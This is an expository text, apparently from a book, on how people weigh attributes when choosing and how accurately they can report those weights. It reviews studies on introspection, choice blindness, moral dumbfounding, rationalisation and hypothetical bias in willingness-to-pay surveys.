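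Goh and Stevens (2021), in *Attribute-based choice*, review studies that tracked people's eye or mouse movements, and conclude that people sometimes compare options one attribute at a time and sometimes assess one option at a time. In one study, people compared by attribute more when there were more options, and went option by option more when each option had more attributes. In another, people choosing between gambles compared by attribute when the numbers were hard to multiply. This evidence is indirect, because someone choosing between two flats might read the two rents one after the other and still work out an overall value for each flat.

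In *Risky decisions are influenced by individual attributes as a function of risk*, Lee, D’Alessandro and colleagues (2023) looked for signs of attribute comparison in people's choices. Forty men each made 240 choices between gambles such as a 90 per cent chance of €20 and a 30 per cent chance of €60. Both are worth €18 on average, but the 90 is by far the largest number on the screen. Which number stood out affected what the men chose, how long they took and how directly they moved the mouse to their answer. This shouldn't happen if people compare only average payoffs. The model that best fitted the group as a whole combined a comparison of average payoffs with separate comparisons of the probabilities and the sums of money. In an unplanned analysis, cautious men also seemed to focus on the probabilities unless the sum was especially large.

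Attitudes to risk complicate experiments like this one. Mezzadri and Woodford (2026), in *Sources of imprecision in integrated value comparisons*, avoided the problem by using a task with a right answer. They showed 112 people seven pairs of numbers in quick succession, one number on the left and one on the right, and paid them for working out which side had the higher average. The researchers used the same numbers several times and changed only the pairing. With three numbers a side, for example, the left might have 20, 50 and 80 and the right 23, 54 and 82:

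| | First pair | Second pair | Third pair | Right side's total lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close pairs | 20 and 23 | 50 and 54 | 80 and 82 | 9 |
| Distant pairs | 20 and 54 | 50 and 82 | 80 and 23 | 9 |

Anyone who kept a separate running total for each side would do equally well with both pairings. People were more accurate when the paired numbers were close, so they must have been comparing within pairs to some extent. Showing the numbers in pairs for less than a second each probably encouraged this, and someone with an evening to think about two flats may compare them differently. In the best model, large differences do not count in strict proportion to their size, and they also make the comparison less reliable. The balance between these two effects varies from person to person. If Ben compares flats in this way, how good flat A seems to him depends partly on the flat he compares it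 with. An economist could then fit different weights to his choices from different pairs of flats, even if what he cares about never changed.

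## How accurately people report the weights behind their choices

The simplest way to find out how Ben chose his flat is to ask him. He might say that rent mattered most and that he would have looked at size only if the rents had been equal. On the layered account, people are only slightly aware of how they decide, so the economist shouldn't expect his answer to be very accurate. Researchers can test this by comparing the weights people report with the weights fitted to their choices. For decades most psychologists expected the two to differ widely, partly because of a 1977 paper.

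### The case against introspection

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes that produce their judgements and choices. When people explain their own behaviour, they may feel that they are introspecting, but mostly they infer what would plausibly cause it, using ideas they share with everyone around them. For example, a guest who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may be right, but an outsider could have given the same explanation. The guest may simply have asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked that nobody he disliked was there.

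In one experiment, passers-by looked at four pairs of nylon stockings on a table and said which pair was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of the 52 participants mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer suggested it, almost all of them denied that it had influenced them. In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name things such as a detergent. Memorising a related pair doubled the chance of a particular answer, in this case "Tide", from 10 to 20 per cent. When asked why they had thought of Tide, students said their mothers used it or they liked the box.

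People also reported influences that had made no difference. Some students watched a film while a power saw ran in the corridor. The noise had no detectable effect on how they rated the film, but 55 per cent said it had lowered at least one of their ratings.

Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their experiments are a poor guide to how often people are wrong in general. They also admitted that some people may have denied the effect of position because they didn't want to look silly.

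Their main argument was that if people know their reasons by introspection, they should know them better than someone who has only heard a description of the situation. To test this, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows asked women to read a job applicant's file and rate her on four qualities. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women then said how each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who never saw the file, predicted how such details would affect their own judgments.

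| Rating | Correlation of women's reports with the real effects | Correlation of women's reports with observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The women knew what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but the observers knew it just as well. On the other three ratings, both groups were wrong in much the same way.

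The mistakes that participants and observers shared are better evidence of guessing than the answers both got right. Introspection and guessing can both lead to a correct answer, but it is much harder to see why introspection would produce the same errors as guessing. However, each woman read only one version of the file, so the researchers could measure the effect of a detail only by comparing group averages, and each correlation rests on five pairs of averages. If one woman found the spilled coffee endearing and another found it careless, both could have correctly reported how it affected them even though the average effect was zero. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) also criticised the comparison with observers as confounded, and Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research as selective.

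### Early comparisons of reported and fitted weights

Few people would give the position of a pair of stockings as a reason for choosing it, but other researchers asked about information that people knew they were using. They had clinical psychologists diagnose patients from personality test scores, or stockbrokers assess shares from figures such as earnings and growth potential. They then used regression to estimate how much weight each expert gave to each score or figure, and asked the expert to state those weights. In 1971 Slovic and Lichtenstein, the psychologists who studied preference reversals, reviewed this research and concluded that every study that allowed a comparison had found serious discrepancies between the stated and estimated weights.

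Nisbett and Wilson noted that nearly all these studies had also found some agreement between the weights people reported and the weights fitted to their choices. They attributed this to training, since a stockbroker has learned how much earnings are supposed to matter and could have stated sensible weights before seeing any shares. They suggested asking experts for their weights in advance, or asking what weights a neighbouring stockbroker would use. If those answers predicted the fitted weights equally well, the experts' reports would not be evidence of introspection.

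Regression also assumes that people weigh the size of every difference between their options. Suppose Ben instead picks whichever flat is better on more attributes, and the flats he sees always differ by 0.1 on rent and by 0.5 on commute. A small advantage in rent then counts as much for him as a large advantage in commute, so the regression will give rent five times the weight of commute. If Ben truthfully says he treated the two equally, the researcher will wrongly conclude that he doesn't know how he chose.

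### A hundred choices between homes

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* by estimating each person's method of choosing as well as their weights. They recruited 300 Americans online for each of three studies. In two studies people chose between imaginary rental homes, and in the third they chose between real films and had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. Everyone made 100 choices, each between two options described in a table by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The researchers told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it.

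Afterwards, people read descriptions of three shortcuts and rated how well each one described what they had done:

- choosing on a single attribute, which is what take-the-best amounts to when the options always differ on the most important one;
- giving equal weight to every attribute that counts at all;
- noting which option is better on each attribute, but not by how much.

The third shortcut can combine with either of the others, so there are six possible methods, including full weighing, which uses no shortcuts. People also reported their weights by rating how much they had cared about each attribute, ticking the attributes that had counted, and naming the one that had counted most.

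Morris and colleagues fitted all six methods to each person's choices. Each method allowed for some random error, as the formula for Anna's two cars did. A flexible method such as full weighing can fit almost any set of choices, so they chose a simpler one unless the flexible one explained the choices clearly better. When they tested this procedure on simulated people whose methods they knew, it identified the right shortcuts more than 80 per cent of the time and recovered the weights almost perfectly. Only about 40 per cent of the real participants had weighed everything. If people in the earlier studies were similar, those studies had fitted the wrong model to most of them.

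| | Homes, first study | Homes, second study | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation of reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Using only each person's top three attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Named their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

Each person's correlation compares their reported weights with their fitted ones across the nine attributes. It is close to 1 if the attributes they said mattered most were the ones that most affected their choices. Doubling all the reported weights would not change the correlation, but they were also close in size to the fitted weights. On a scale from −1 to 1, the two differed by 0.12 to 0.21 on average.

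About half the people in the home studies chose on a single attribute and could get a nearly perfect correlation just by naming it, but the correlations fall only slightly when these people are excluded. The correlations also stay fairly high, at least for homes, when only the three most important attributes count, which suggests that people knew more than which attributes they had ignored.

People knew less about their methods. Between 35 and 47 per cent of participants correctly reported which of the six they had used. That is more than the one in six expected from random guessing, but about the same as someone would get by always denying using a shortcut, since about 40 per cent of people weighed everything. People who had used a particular shortcut were about twice as likely to report it as people who hadn't, so the reports do contain some information about method. But a researcher couldn't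 rely on what any one person said.

The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to forecast the results of the home studies. On average, they underestimated how well people know their weights, forecasting a correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more. Senior academics gave the lowest forecasts, with an average of 0.32. The average forecast for the share of people who would name their method correctly was 36 per cent, which was almost exactly right.

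### Comparing people with paid observers

Morris and colleagues then repeated Nisbett and Wilson's test with much better-informed observers. Each observer went through all 100 choices of one earlier participant, clicked on the option that person had chosen, and answered the same questions about them. The researchers paid observers more for more accurate answers, an incentive the original participants did not have.

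Observers' reports matched the fitted weights less well than those of the people who had made the choices. The average correlation for homes was about 0.63 for observers and 0.80 for the choosers, and for films it was 0.32 and 0.57. The choosers were also 24 to 35 per cent more likely to name the right method, though the statistical evidence for that difference is weaker.

This contradicts Nisbett and Wilson's prediction that people would generally do no better than observers. The observers had seen every choice and had the same general ideas about homes and films as the participants, so the participants must have known something more. Much of the participants' accuracy may still have come from information available to anyone, since an observer could reach 0.63.

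People may have drawn this extra knowledge from what they already knew about their tastes, rather than from watching themselves choose. Ben may have known for years that he hates long commutes, and he could report a high weight on commuting without noticing anything about his latest decisions. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the person they were judging in traits such as age and background. Neither finding rules it out, because someone can know that he hates commuting without having rented many flats. Researchers could test this by asking people for their weights before they choose, as Nisbett and Wilson proposed. If those forecasts were as accurate as the later reports, people would be drawing on what they already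 knew about their tastes. Morris and colleagues suggest another test, in which researchers use a subtle visual cue to change how people choose and see whether they can report the change.

An economist who only wants to know Ben's weights may not mind how he knows them. A bigger concern is that the experiment made the weights easy to report. The table named every attribute, the choices had little at stake, and making a hundred similar decisions in a row may push people towards simple rules that are easy to describe. The instruction to pay attention probably helped too. Nisbett and Wilson had themselves allowed that people might do better if told to watch their own thinking. Morris and colleagues also dropped between 16 and 22 per cent of the original participants, for reasons such as inattention and misunderstanding the questions, and those people might have given worse reports.

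Accuracy also varied widely between people, with some almost perfect and others worse than chance. Differences in method, model fit and understanding of the questions explained at most about a quarter of this variation. Reasoning ability, attention, experience and how much insight people thought they had into themselves did not reliably predict accuracy, so people who feel that they know themselves well may not. Some of the variation is probably noise, because each person's correlation is based on only nine attributes.

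### The Knowledge of Weights studies

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, used a much shorter task, which they call Knowledge of Weights. People made 14 choices, each between three homes with six attributes, and then divided 100 points among the attributes to show how they believed they had chosen. Fourteen choices say little about one person, so the researchers used a technique from market research that fills the gaps with information from the rest of the sample. It estimates a utility for each level of an attribute, such as a short or a long commute. The weight is then

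weight = 100 × (best level − worst level) / (sum of these gaps for all attributes)

If the gaps for rent, size and commute are 6, 3 and 1, the weights are 60, 30 and 10.

In the first study, the weights people reported had an average correlation of 0.54 with the weights fitted to their choices. When 825 other people chose between homes, jobs, colleges or romantic partners, the averages were between 0.48 and 0.51. The average was 0.39 for pop songs.

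These figures look worse than those of Morris and colleagues, but they measure something different. Cash and Oppenheimer took one attribute at a time and compared people with each other. Suppose Ben and his friend Cara have these weights:

| | Rent | Size | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben, fitted | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Ben, reported | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Cara, fitted | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Cara, reported | 60 | 30 | 10 |

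Ben and Cara each rank their own weights correctly, and for each of them the correlation between reported and actual weights across the three attributes is above 0.99. But Ben gives rent more weight than Cara does and reports a lower weight for it than she does, so their reports are inaccurate when used to compare one person with the other.

Fourteen choices also give only a rough estimate of a person's weights. Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who chose exactly according to their reported weights, and even these simulated people scored only 0.59 to 0.65. The researchers also measured how often a person's reported and fitted weights would lead to different choices. This happened 14 to 17 per cent of the time for real people, 6 to 7 per cent for the simulated perfect reporters and 67 per cent for random choosers. On that measure, people were about 85 per cent of the way from random to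 perfect.

In the first study, 239 people did the task again a day or two later, so the researchers could see how well each set of weights predicted choices on another day:

| | Choices from the same session | Choices from the other session |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted weights | 93% | 83% |
| Reported weights | 83% | 81% |

The fitted weights lost most of their lead when predicting new choices, as regression did on cases it had not learned from. Asking people about six attributes therefore predicted their later choices almost as well as watching them choose 14 times. The comparison somewhat favored the reported weights, because the researchers used the fitted model to determine each person's order of preference among the levels of an attribute. Still, when a reported weight and a fitted weight disagree, the fitted weight may be wrong.

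People described themselves more consistently than they chose. Between the two sessions, the weights they reported correlated at 0.76 on average, while the weights fitted to their choices correlated at only 0.47. Simulated people who kept their first-day preferences reached 0.75, so imprecise measurement explains only part of the gap. People may have a stable idea of what they value but apply it inconsistently, or they may have remembered their answers from the day before.

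Knowledge of Weights assumes that everyone uses weights, which is the weakness Morris and colleagues set out to avoid. Its estimates are also pulled towards the sample average, and the highest for any attribute was about 70 per cent, so someone who truthfully said they looked only at the mortgage would seem to be exaggerating. However, Cash and Oppenheimer reasonably object to the alternative, arguing that studies with a hundred or more choices tire people and push them towards using one attribute, which they might not do in ordinary life.

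Their study of songs shows another limit of choosing from tables. People picked one of three songs from a description of its tempo, length and other attributes, and then listened to all three. Only 40 per cent most enjoyed the song they had picked, compared with the third expected by chance. People whose reported weights were closer to their fitted ones lost somewhat less enjoyment by picking the wrong song, but the correlation was only about 0.2. A person could therefore know exactly how much weight they gave tempo in a table and still be poor at predicting which song they would like.

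*Worth the Weight* extends the homes task to language models and compares them with 436 people. ChatGPT-4o reported the weights behind its choices less accurately than the people did, while three more advanced models did as well as the people or better.

*What You Bring to the Table* (Farber, 2026), an undergraduate thesis on food, compared the attribute that 471 people ranked highest with the one that mattered most in their choices. The two matched for only 12.9 per cent of people, and with nine attributes, chance alone would give about 11 per cent. But each person made only 27 choices, whereas Morris and colleagues used 100 because their simulations had shown that they needed a large number. If the top attribute in people's choices was often due to chance, even people with perfect self-knowledge would have failed to name it. More than half the participants also didn't fit any systematic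 strategy, which could mean that food choices are unusually complicated or that 27 choices were too few to reveal a pattern.

### What people can and cannot report

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people would report an influence correctly when it was easy to notice, was a plausible cause of the choice, and had few plausible rivals. The attributes in a table meet the first two conditions, whereas the position of some stockings is an implausible cause that people don't think to mention. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, although the comparison with observers suggests that people have more private knowledge of their weights than Nisbett and Wilson believed.

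When people can see the attributes of their options, they can usually say which ones mattered and roughly how much. They are much less reliable about how they used those attributes to choose. They are worst at reporting influences that don't seem like reasons, such as the order of the options or the irrelevant digits that changed what people would pay for chocolate. The layered account therefore underestimates how well people can report weights, at least in simple choices, but is more accurate about shortcuts. If Anna had compared cars in a table and then rated each attribute in private, she would probably have known that comfort and looks mattered more to her than economy.

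Even an accurate report of the weights can leave out something important, because a choice also depends on the scores. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a foreign accent and was friendly in one version and cold in the other. Most of those who saw the cold version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating, while most of those who saw the friendly version liked them. The students denied that their feelings about the teacher had affected these ratings. Those who saw the cold version said they disliked him because of his accent, appearance and mannerisms, when in fact their dislike of him had lowered their ratings of all three.

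Ben could make the same mistake with a flat. If the agent is charming, Ben may think the rooms look bigger and then say, correctly, that size counted for a lot. He would be reporting his weight accurately without realising that the agent's charm had influenced his choice. Morris and colleagues could not have detected this error, because they gave everyone the scores in tables.

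## Reasons made up after the choice

If Ben gives the wrong reason for choosing a flat, nobody else can easily prove it, because they can't see what went on in his head. In 2005, researchers at Lund University in Sweden avoided this problem by asking people to explain choices they had not made.

### The swapped photographs

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then laid the photographs face down, slid the chosen one across the table, and sometimes asked why the person had chosen it. In three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had not chosen.

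People noticed 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26 per cent when the swaps they identified afterwards were included. They were no better at noticing when the two faces looked very different. Unlimited time to choose helped a little, but even with unlimited time and dissimilar faces, people noticed no more than 27 per cent of swaps at the time. When the researchers described such an experiment to those who had noticed nothing, 84 per cent said they would have spotted the trick.

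People explained the wrong photograph about as easily as the right one. Independent raters found the two sets of explanations equally detailed, emotional and confident. Some people praised a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. This is confabulation, a sincere but false account of why one did something. Others described the face they had really chosen, for instance by mentioning a smile while holding a photograph of a solemn-looking woman. Answers like "she has a nice face" could have applied to either face.

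Because the two sets of explanations were so alike, Johansson and colleagues raised the possibility that people usually make up reasons for their real choices too. The similarity is weak evidence for that, since a true account and a mistaken one can sound the same. People can also report fairly well how much weight they gave each feature after a long series of choices. Someone may know that she generally likes dark hair and still invent a reason for choosing one photograph.

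Other researchers have reproduced the effect, known as choice blindness, with the taste of jam, the smell of tea and moral judgements. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* argues that forgetting alone cannot explain it. Some people may notice a swap and keep quiet. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) ran a computer version with 32 people in Singapore, who reported 17 per cent of the swaps immediately. By the end of the session, three-quarters had reported at least one swap, though some may have been guessing.

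### Do later preferences follow the false choice?

Taya and colleagues also asked people to rate each face separately, on the same day and again about two weeks later. For the 25 people who rated the faces both times, the table shows how much higher they rated the face they had originally chosen than the one they had rejected, in standard deviations of their own ratings.

| | Same day | About two weeks later |
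|---|---|---|
| Chose without explaining | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Explained their real choice | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Explained the swapped face | 0.38 | 0.55 |

Explaining a real choice widened the gap, and explaining a false one narrowed it. Two weeks later, both effects had gone.

This comparison avoids a flaw in much of the older research on whether choosing something makes people like it more. In a typical experiment, people rate various goods, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's falls. But suppose Anna has always slightly preferred a toaster to a radio, and her first ratings were too rough to show it. She will probably choose the toaster and then rate it above the radio, even though she likes each as much as before. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, a review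 of such methods, explains that the problem disappears when the choice does not reflect the person's preference. With the faces, the flaw would have widened the gap in all three rows, so it can't explain why the swap narrowed the gap.

Political opinions changed for longer in a study by Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. 140 people at Lund rated their agreement with twelve proposals, such as putting the state back in charge of schools, on a scale from 0 to 100. The experimenter then went over four of the answers with each person on a tablet, which had secretly moved two of them to the opposite side of the scale. Half the participants only read out and confirmed each position, while the other half also explained it. Everyone could change an answer that looked wrong, and they corrected 48 per cent of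 the altered ones. They were most likely to correct an answer when their original opinion was extreme and they had been confident in it.

Participants then rated the same proposals on paper a few minutes later and again after about a week. The figures show how often they had changed sides since their original answer:

| | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Altered answers they had accepted | 73% | 41% |
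| Altered answers they had corrected | 10% | 10% |
| Unaltered answers | 11% | 12% |

The top row exaggerates the trick's effect, because people tended to accept false answers on questions where their opinions were weak and might easily have changed anyway. Comparing all the altered answers with all the unaltered ones is fairer, since the tablet randomly chose which answers to alter. By that measure, the trick moved opinions by about 13 points within minutes and by 4 to 5 points after a week, modest shifts that are hard to attribute to anything else.

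The evidence that giving reasons increases the change needs similar care. Compared with answers people corrected, accepted answers shifted by about 17 points when people only confirmed them and by about 26 when they also explained them. But people who had to explain also corrected more of the false answers, so the ones they accepted may have been those they cared about least. Across all the altered answers, explaining made no reliable difference. A second experiment, with 232 people, did reproduce the larger shift for accepted answers. Strandberg's doctoral thesis *The malleability of political attitudes*, based on studies run close to real elections, also gives made-up reasoning an important role in the change.

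### Moral dumbfounding

In 2000, the psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy studied what happens when people cannot find a reason for a moral judgement. They interviewed students about several stories. In the best known, a brother and sister, Mark and Julie, decide to have sex while on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, never do it again, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most students said this was wrong. When they mentioned birth defects or emotional damage, the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled these out. Many dropped one reason after another but kept their verdict, and some said they just knew it was wrong. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding and took it as evidence that moral judgements usually come from quick feelings, with reasons added later. In this case, an obvious possible source of the feeling is an inborn aversion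 to sex with siblings.

Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman objected in 2015 that the students may have had good reasons, which the interviewer had dismissed. In their own studies, many people did not believe the story's claim that the siblings would come to no harm. Others thought that breaking a rule against incest was wrong in itself. Once the researchers set aside people with either reason, almost nobody was left who condemned the act without a reason.

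Doubting the story is sensible, because nobody could promise two real siblings that they would never regret it. But a person may agree with a reason that a researcher offers without having used it. Cillian McHugh and colleagues later counted people as having a reason only if they had both endorsed it and mentioned it themselves, and again found dumbfounded people. Few participants applied their worry about harm consistently to other risky activities. So dumbfounding probably happens, but Haidt's interviews exaggerated how common it is, because he counted disbelief in the story as a lack of reasons.

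### Why inventing reasons might be useful

Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, asks why evolution would have produced minds that make up reasons and then believe them. People who rationalise act first, then work out which beliefs and desires would have made the act sensible, and adopt them as their own. This reverses the order of rational action, in which people work out what to do from the beliefs and desires they already have.

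Earlier theories mostly describe how people come to make up reasons after a choice. In Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, people feel uncomfortable when their actions don't fit their thoughts, and change their thoughts to relieve the discomfort. Daryl Bem thought that people learn about their own attitudes much as an observer would, by watching what they do. Cushman accepts much of these theories but thinks they leave out what people gain from making up reasons.

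Cushman's answer is that instinct, habit and norms often lead people to act without any relevant belief or desire. For example, a baby who crawls to the edge of a drop pulls back by instinct, without believing that heights are dangerous. The baby might then conclude that they are. This belief doesn't explain why the baby pulled back, because the baby didn't hold it at the time, but it is true and the baby can use it in later plans. Cushman therefore calls rationalisation a "useful fiction". Natural selection has shaped people's instincts, rewards their habits, and cultural evolution their norms, so all three contain information about what tends to work. Rationalising puts that information into a form people can use in planning.

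One of his examples is a taboo in Fiji against eating certain seafood while pregnant or nursing. Most of the forbidden species are toxic and especially risky for babies. Suppose a mother avoids one of these fish only because everyone else does. She notices that she never eats it, wonders why, and decides it must be bad for babies. She already wants her baby to be healthy, so the new belief gives her goals that were not part of the taboo, such as keeping the fish off the baby's plate and not serving it to sick relatives.

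These goals are instrumental values, since she wants the baby to avoid the fish so that it stays healthy. She could instead have explained her behaviour by supposing that she simply dislikes the fish, and then come to dislike it. The norm would then have given her a new terminal value.

Rationalising is useful only if people tend to invent reasons that are true. Cushman compares the process to a form of Bayesian inference:

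P(beliefs and desires | act) ∝ P(act | beliefs and desires) × P(beliefs and desires)

A good explanation must make the act likely and have been plausible beforehand. If someone jumps back from a snake, the belief that snakes bite and the belief that they shoot crossbows would both explain the jump, but the person will conclude that snakes bite because that was more plausible to begin with.

With some made-up numbers, we can see when the mother's invented reason will be right. Say she starts out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that the fish is dangerous. She assumes that someone who planned her meals would always avoid it with probability 0.9 if it were dangerous and 0.1 if it were harmless. Having always avoided it, she should now put the chance of danger at

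(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69

She was following a taboo rather than planning her meals this way, so the right question is how often taboos forbid dangerous fish.

| | Chance that the fish is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Before she thinks about her behaviour | 0.20 |
| After she invents her reason | 0.69 |
| Correct figure if 60% of dangerous fish and 10% of harmless fish are taboo | 0.60 |
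| Correct figure if taboos have nothing to do with danger | 0.20 |

If taboos track danger, her false story brings her close to the truth. If they don't, it makes her confident without good reason.

### How often does it pay?

In a commentary published in the same journal as Cushman's article, Jake Quilty-Dunn argued that people rationalise mainly to go on believing that they are good and competent, which keeps them motivated. In one study he cites, people who had just eaten beef jerky were less inclined to think that cows have emotions than people who had eaten cashews. People learn nothing about cows by eating beef, so it is hard to see what information they could have extracted. In his reply, Cushman accepted that this motivated reasoning differs from the process he had described and has a different function. His answer is reasonable, but it narrows his theory and means that researchers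 need a way to tell which of the two they are observing.

Other commentators suggested that people invent reasons mostly for the benefit of an audience. Cushman's article allows that this explains part of the behaviour.

Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer thought the evidence for rationalisation was exaggerated. Cushman relies partly on an experiment by Tali Sharot and colleagues, which tricked people into thinking they had subliminally chosen between two holidays. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* notes that the trick made people like the "chosen" option more only if they thought they, rather than a computer, had made the choice. Dahl and Waltzer pointed out that ratings rose by only 0.08 on a six-point scale, for holidays that people had initially rated equally. They concluded that rationalisation is rare and occurs mainly in choices between similar options. The political experiment fits their point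 about similar options, since people were more likely to accept false answers when their opinions were weak. But some of those opinions crossed the midline and were still across it a week later, which is a bigger change than settling a choice between two equally liked options.

When researchers interviewed the Fijian mothers, most already believed that the forbidden foods could harm their babies, so they may have been following a reason all along. Cushman could answer that the taboo came first and the belief grew out of it. The interviews don't show which came first, and the mothers may have learned both the belief and the rule from their own mothers.

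Habits are a difficult case for the theory. Samantha Berthelette and Christopher Kalbach argued that when a habit works, people already had the belief and desire behind it, and when it misfires, they just admit the mistake. When Anna set off to buy paint but drove towards the school out of habit, she would hardly have decided that she wanted to go there. Cushman himself expects people not to draw lessons from obvious mistakes, such as jumping away from a rubber snake. But he thinks habits can still teach people useful intermediate goals. A tennis player who always rushes to the net after serving may realise that this puts her opponent under pressure, and then plan with that goal in mind.

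Cushman claims that rationalisation is beneficial on average, though sometimes harmful. Jason D'Cruz replied that this is an empirical conjecture. He imagines a man who hides his credit card debt from his wife and tells himself that the truth would make her unbearably anxious. The man has added a convenient falsehood to the beliefs he plans with, without extracting any wisdom from instinct or custom, and he may lose his marriage as a result. Rebecca Saxe and Daniel Nettle found little evidence in Cushman's article that people benefit, and suggested ways to look for it. If Cushman is right, people who explain their past actions to themselves more often should make better plans, and preventing them from doing so should make their plans worse. They added that people who constantly go over their past actions tend to be more anxious and depressed, and not especially good at planning.

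Choice blindness experiments show that people sometimes adopt a preference after defending it. They can't show that rationalisation benefits people, because the experimenter picks the false choice and it contains no information about what is good for the participant.

### Reports that become true

Adina Roskies, another of the commentators, pointed out a consequence of Cushman's theory. If people adopt the reasons they invent, those reasons will guide some of their later actions, so an explanation that was false when they first gave it will often be true when they give it again.

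The same could happen to Anna's remark that fuel economy matters most, which didn't fit her choice of the estate. Suppose she repeats it to friends for several years, finds arguments for it and comes to believe it, so that her weights become 0.5 for economy and 0.25 each for comfort and looks. If she then chooses between two cars with the same scores as before, the hatchback gets 6.75 and the estate 6.5, so she buys the hatchback. An economist who saw only the second purchase might conclude that she had known her own weights all along.

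Her stated preference would then have helped cause her later values. The layered account doesn't allow for this, since it treats words as a partial report of weights that already exist. So when people's statements match their later choices, a researcher can't assume that the statements were accurate when people made them. This could be a problem for studies that ask people for their weights and then watch what they choose on another day. It isn't a problem for the study in which people chose between homes a hundred times, because they reported their weights only after they had finished choosing.

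Researchers could test whether stating a preference strengthens it by asking a random half of a group of car buyers what matters most to them, then comparing both halves' next purchases with their earlier ones. If it does, the buyers who answered should shift towards cars that fit their answers, and the others should show no such shift.

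## Why answers to questions differ from real choices

Suppose a researcher asks Anna whether she would pay £500 extra for a car with lower emissions. She says yes, but when a dealer offers her one a month later, she turns it down. There are at least four possible explanations:

- Nothing was at stake. Saying yes was free, so she had no reason to think about what else £500 would buy.
- The question described a situation unlike the real one. It mentioned only emissions and price, but at the dealer's she also noticed the seats, and remembered that the boiler needed replacing.
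- She wanted to look good. She knew she wouldn't pay but didn't want to seem selfish.
- She had deceived herself. She sincerely believed that she cared enough about emissions to pay, partly because it was a pleasant thing to believe.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. A promise of anonymity might get Anna to tell the truth if she was being polite, but it wouldn't help if she believed her own answer.

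### What people say they would pay

Governments sometimes need to know how much people value things that aren't sold, such as a clean river or a nature reserve, so economists ask people how much they would pay for them. The amount by which these answers exceed real payments is called hypothetical bias. To measure it, researchers ask one group what they would pay for something and have another group actually pay for it.

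Several meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, have estimated the size of hypothetical bias. *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?* (List and Gallet, 2001) combined 29 experimental studies. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) combined 28, and a later analysis, *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, combined 87. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt) covered 77 studies of ordinary products.

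| | Stated amount divided by real amount |
|---|---|
| List and Gallet | about 3 |
| Murphy and colleagues, mean | 2.60 |
| Murphy and colleagues, median | 1.35 |
| *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* | about 2 |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt, consumer goods only | about 1.2 |

In the typical comparison Murphy and colleagues examined, people overstated what they would pay by about a third. The mean overstatement is much higher than this median because of a few extreme results, including one in which people said they would pay 25 times what they really paid. Murphy and colleagues left out studies that collected the stated amounts by one method and the real amounts by another, since the change of method could have caused part of the gap.

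Hypothetical bias seems to grow with the amount. In one of the paper's models, people who say they would pay $10 would actually pay about that much, while people who say $32.50 would pay half. But in the paper's simplest model, people overstate by a factor of 1.84 at about $7, so these predictions are rough. According to the paper, there is no theory of hypothetical bias to show which model is right.

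Real payments can also mislead us about what people value. Murphy and colleagues assume that real payments reveal what a thing is worth to people. That is reasonable for a box of chocolates but less so for a nature reserve, because someone who values the reserve may still give nothing and hope that others will pay for it. When people say they would pay more for a public good than they really do, some of the apparent exaggeration could therefore come from their paying less than the good is worth to them.

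### Which corrections work

Economists have tried to reduce people's tendency to overstate what they would pay, both before and after they answer. In a "cheap talk" script, the interviewer explains this tendency and asks people to answer as if the money were real. In a certainty correction, people who say yes then rate how sure they are, and the researcher counts only the surest as a yes. Suppose 50 out of 100 people say they would give £20 to a nature reserve, and 30 of them rate their certainty at 8 out of 10 or higher. If the researcher counts only those 30, the estimate falls from 50 to 30 per cent.

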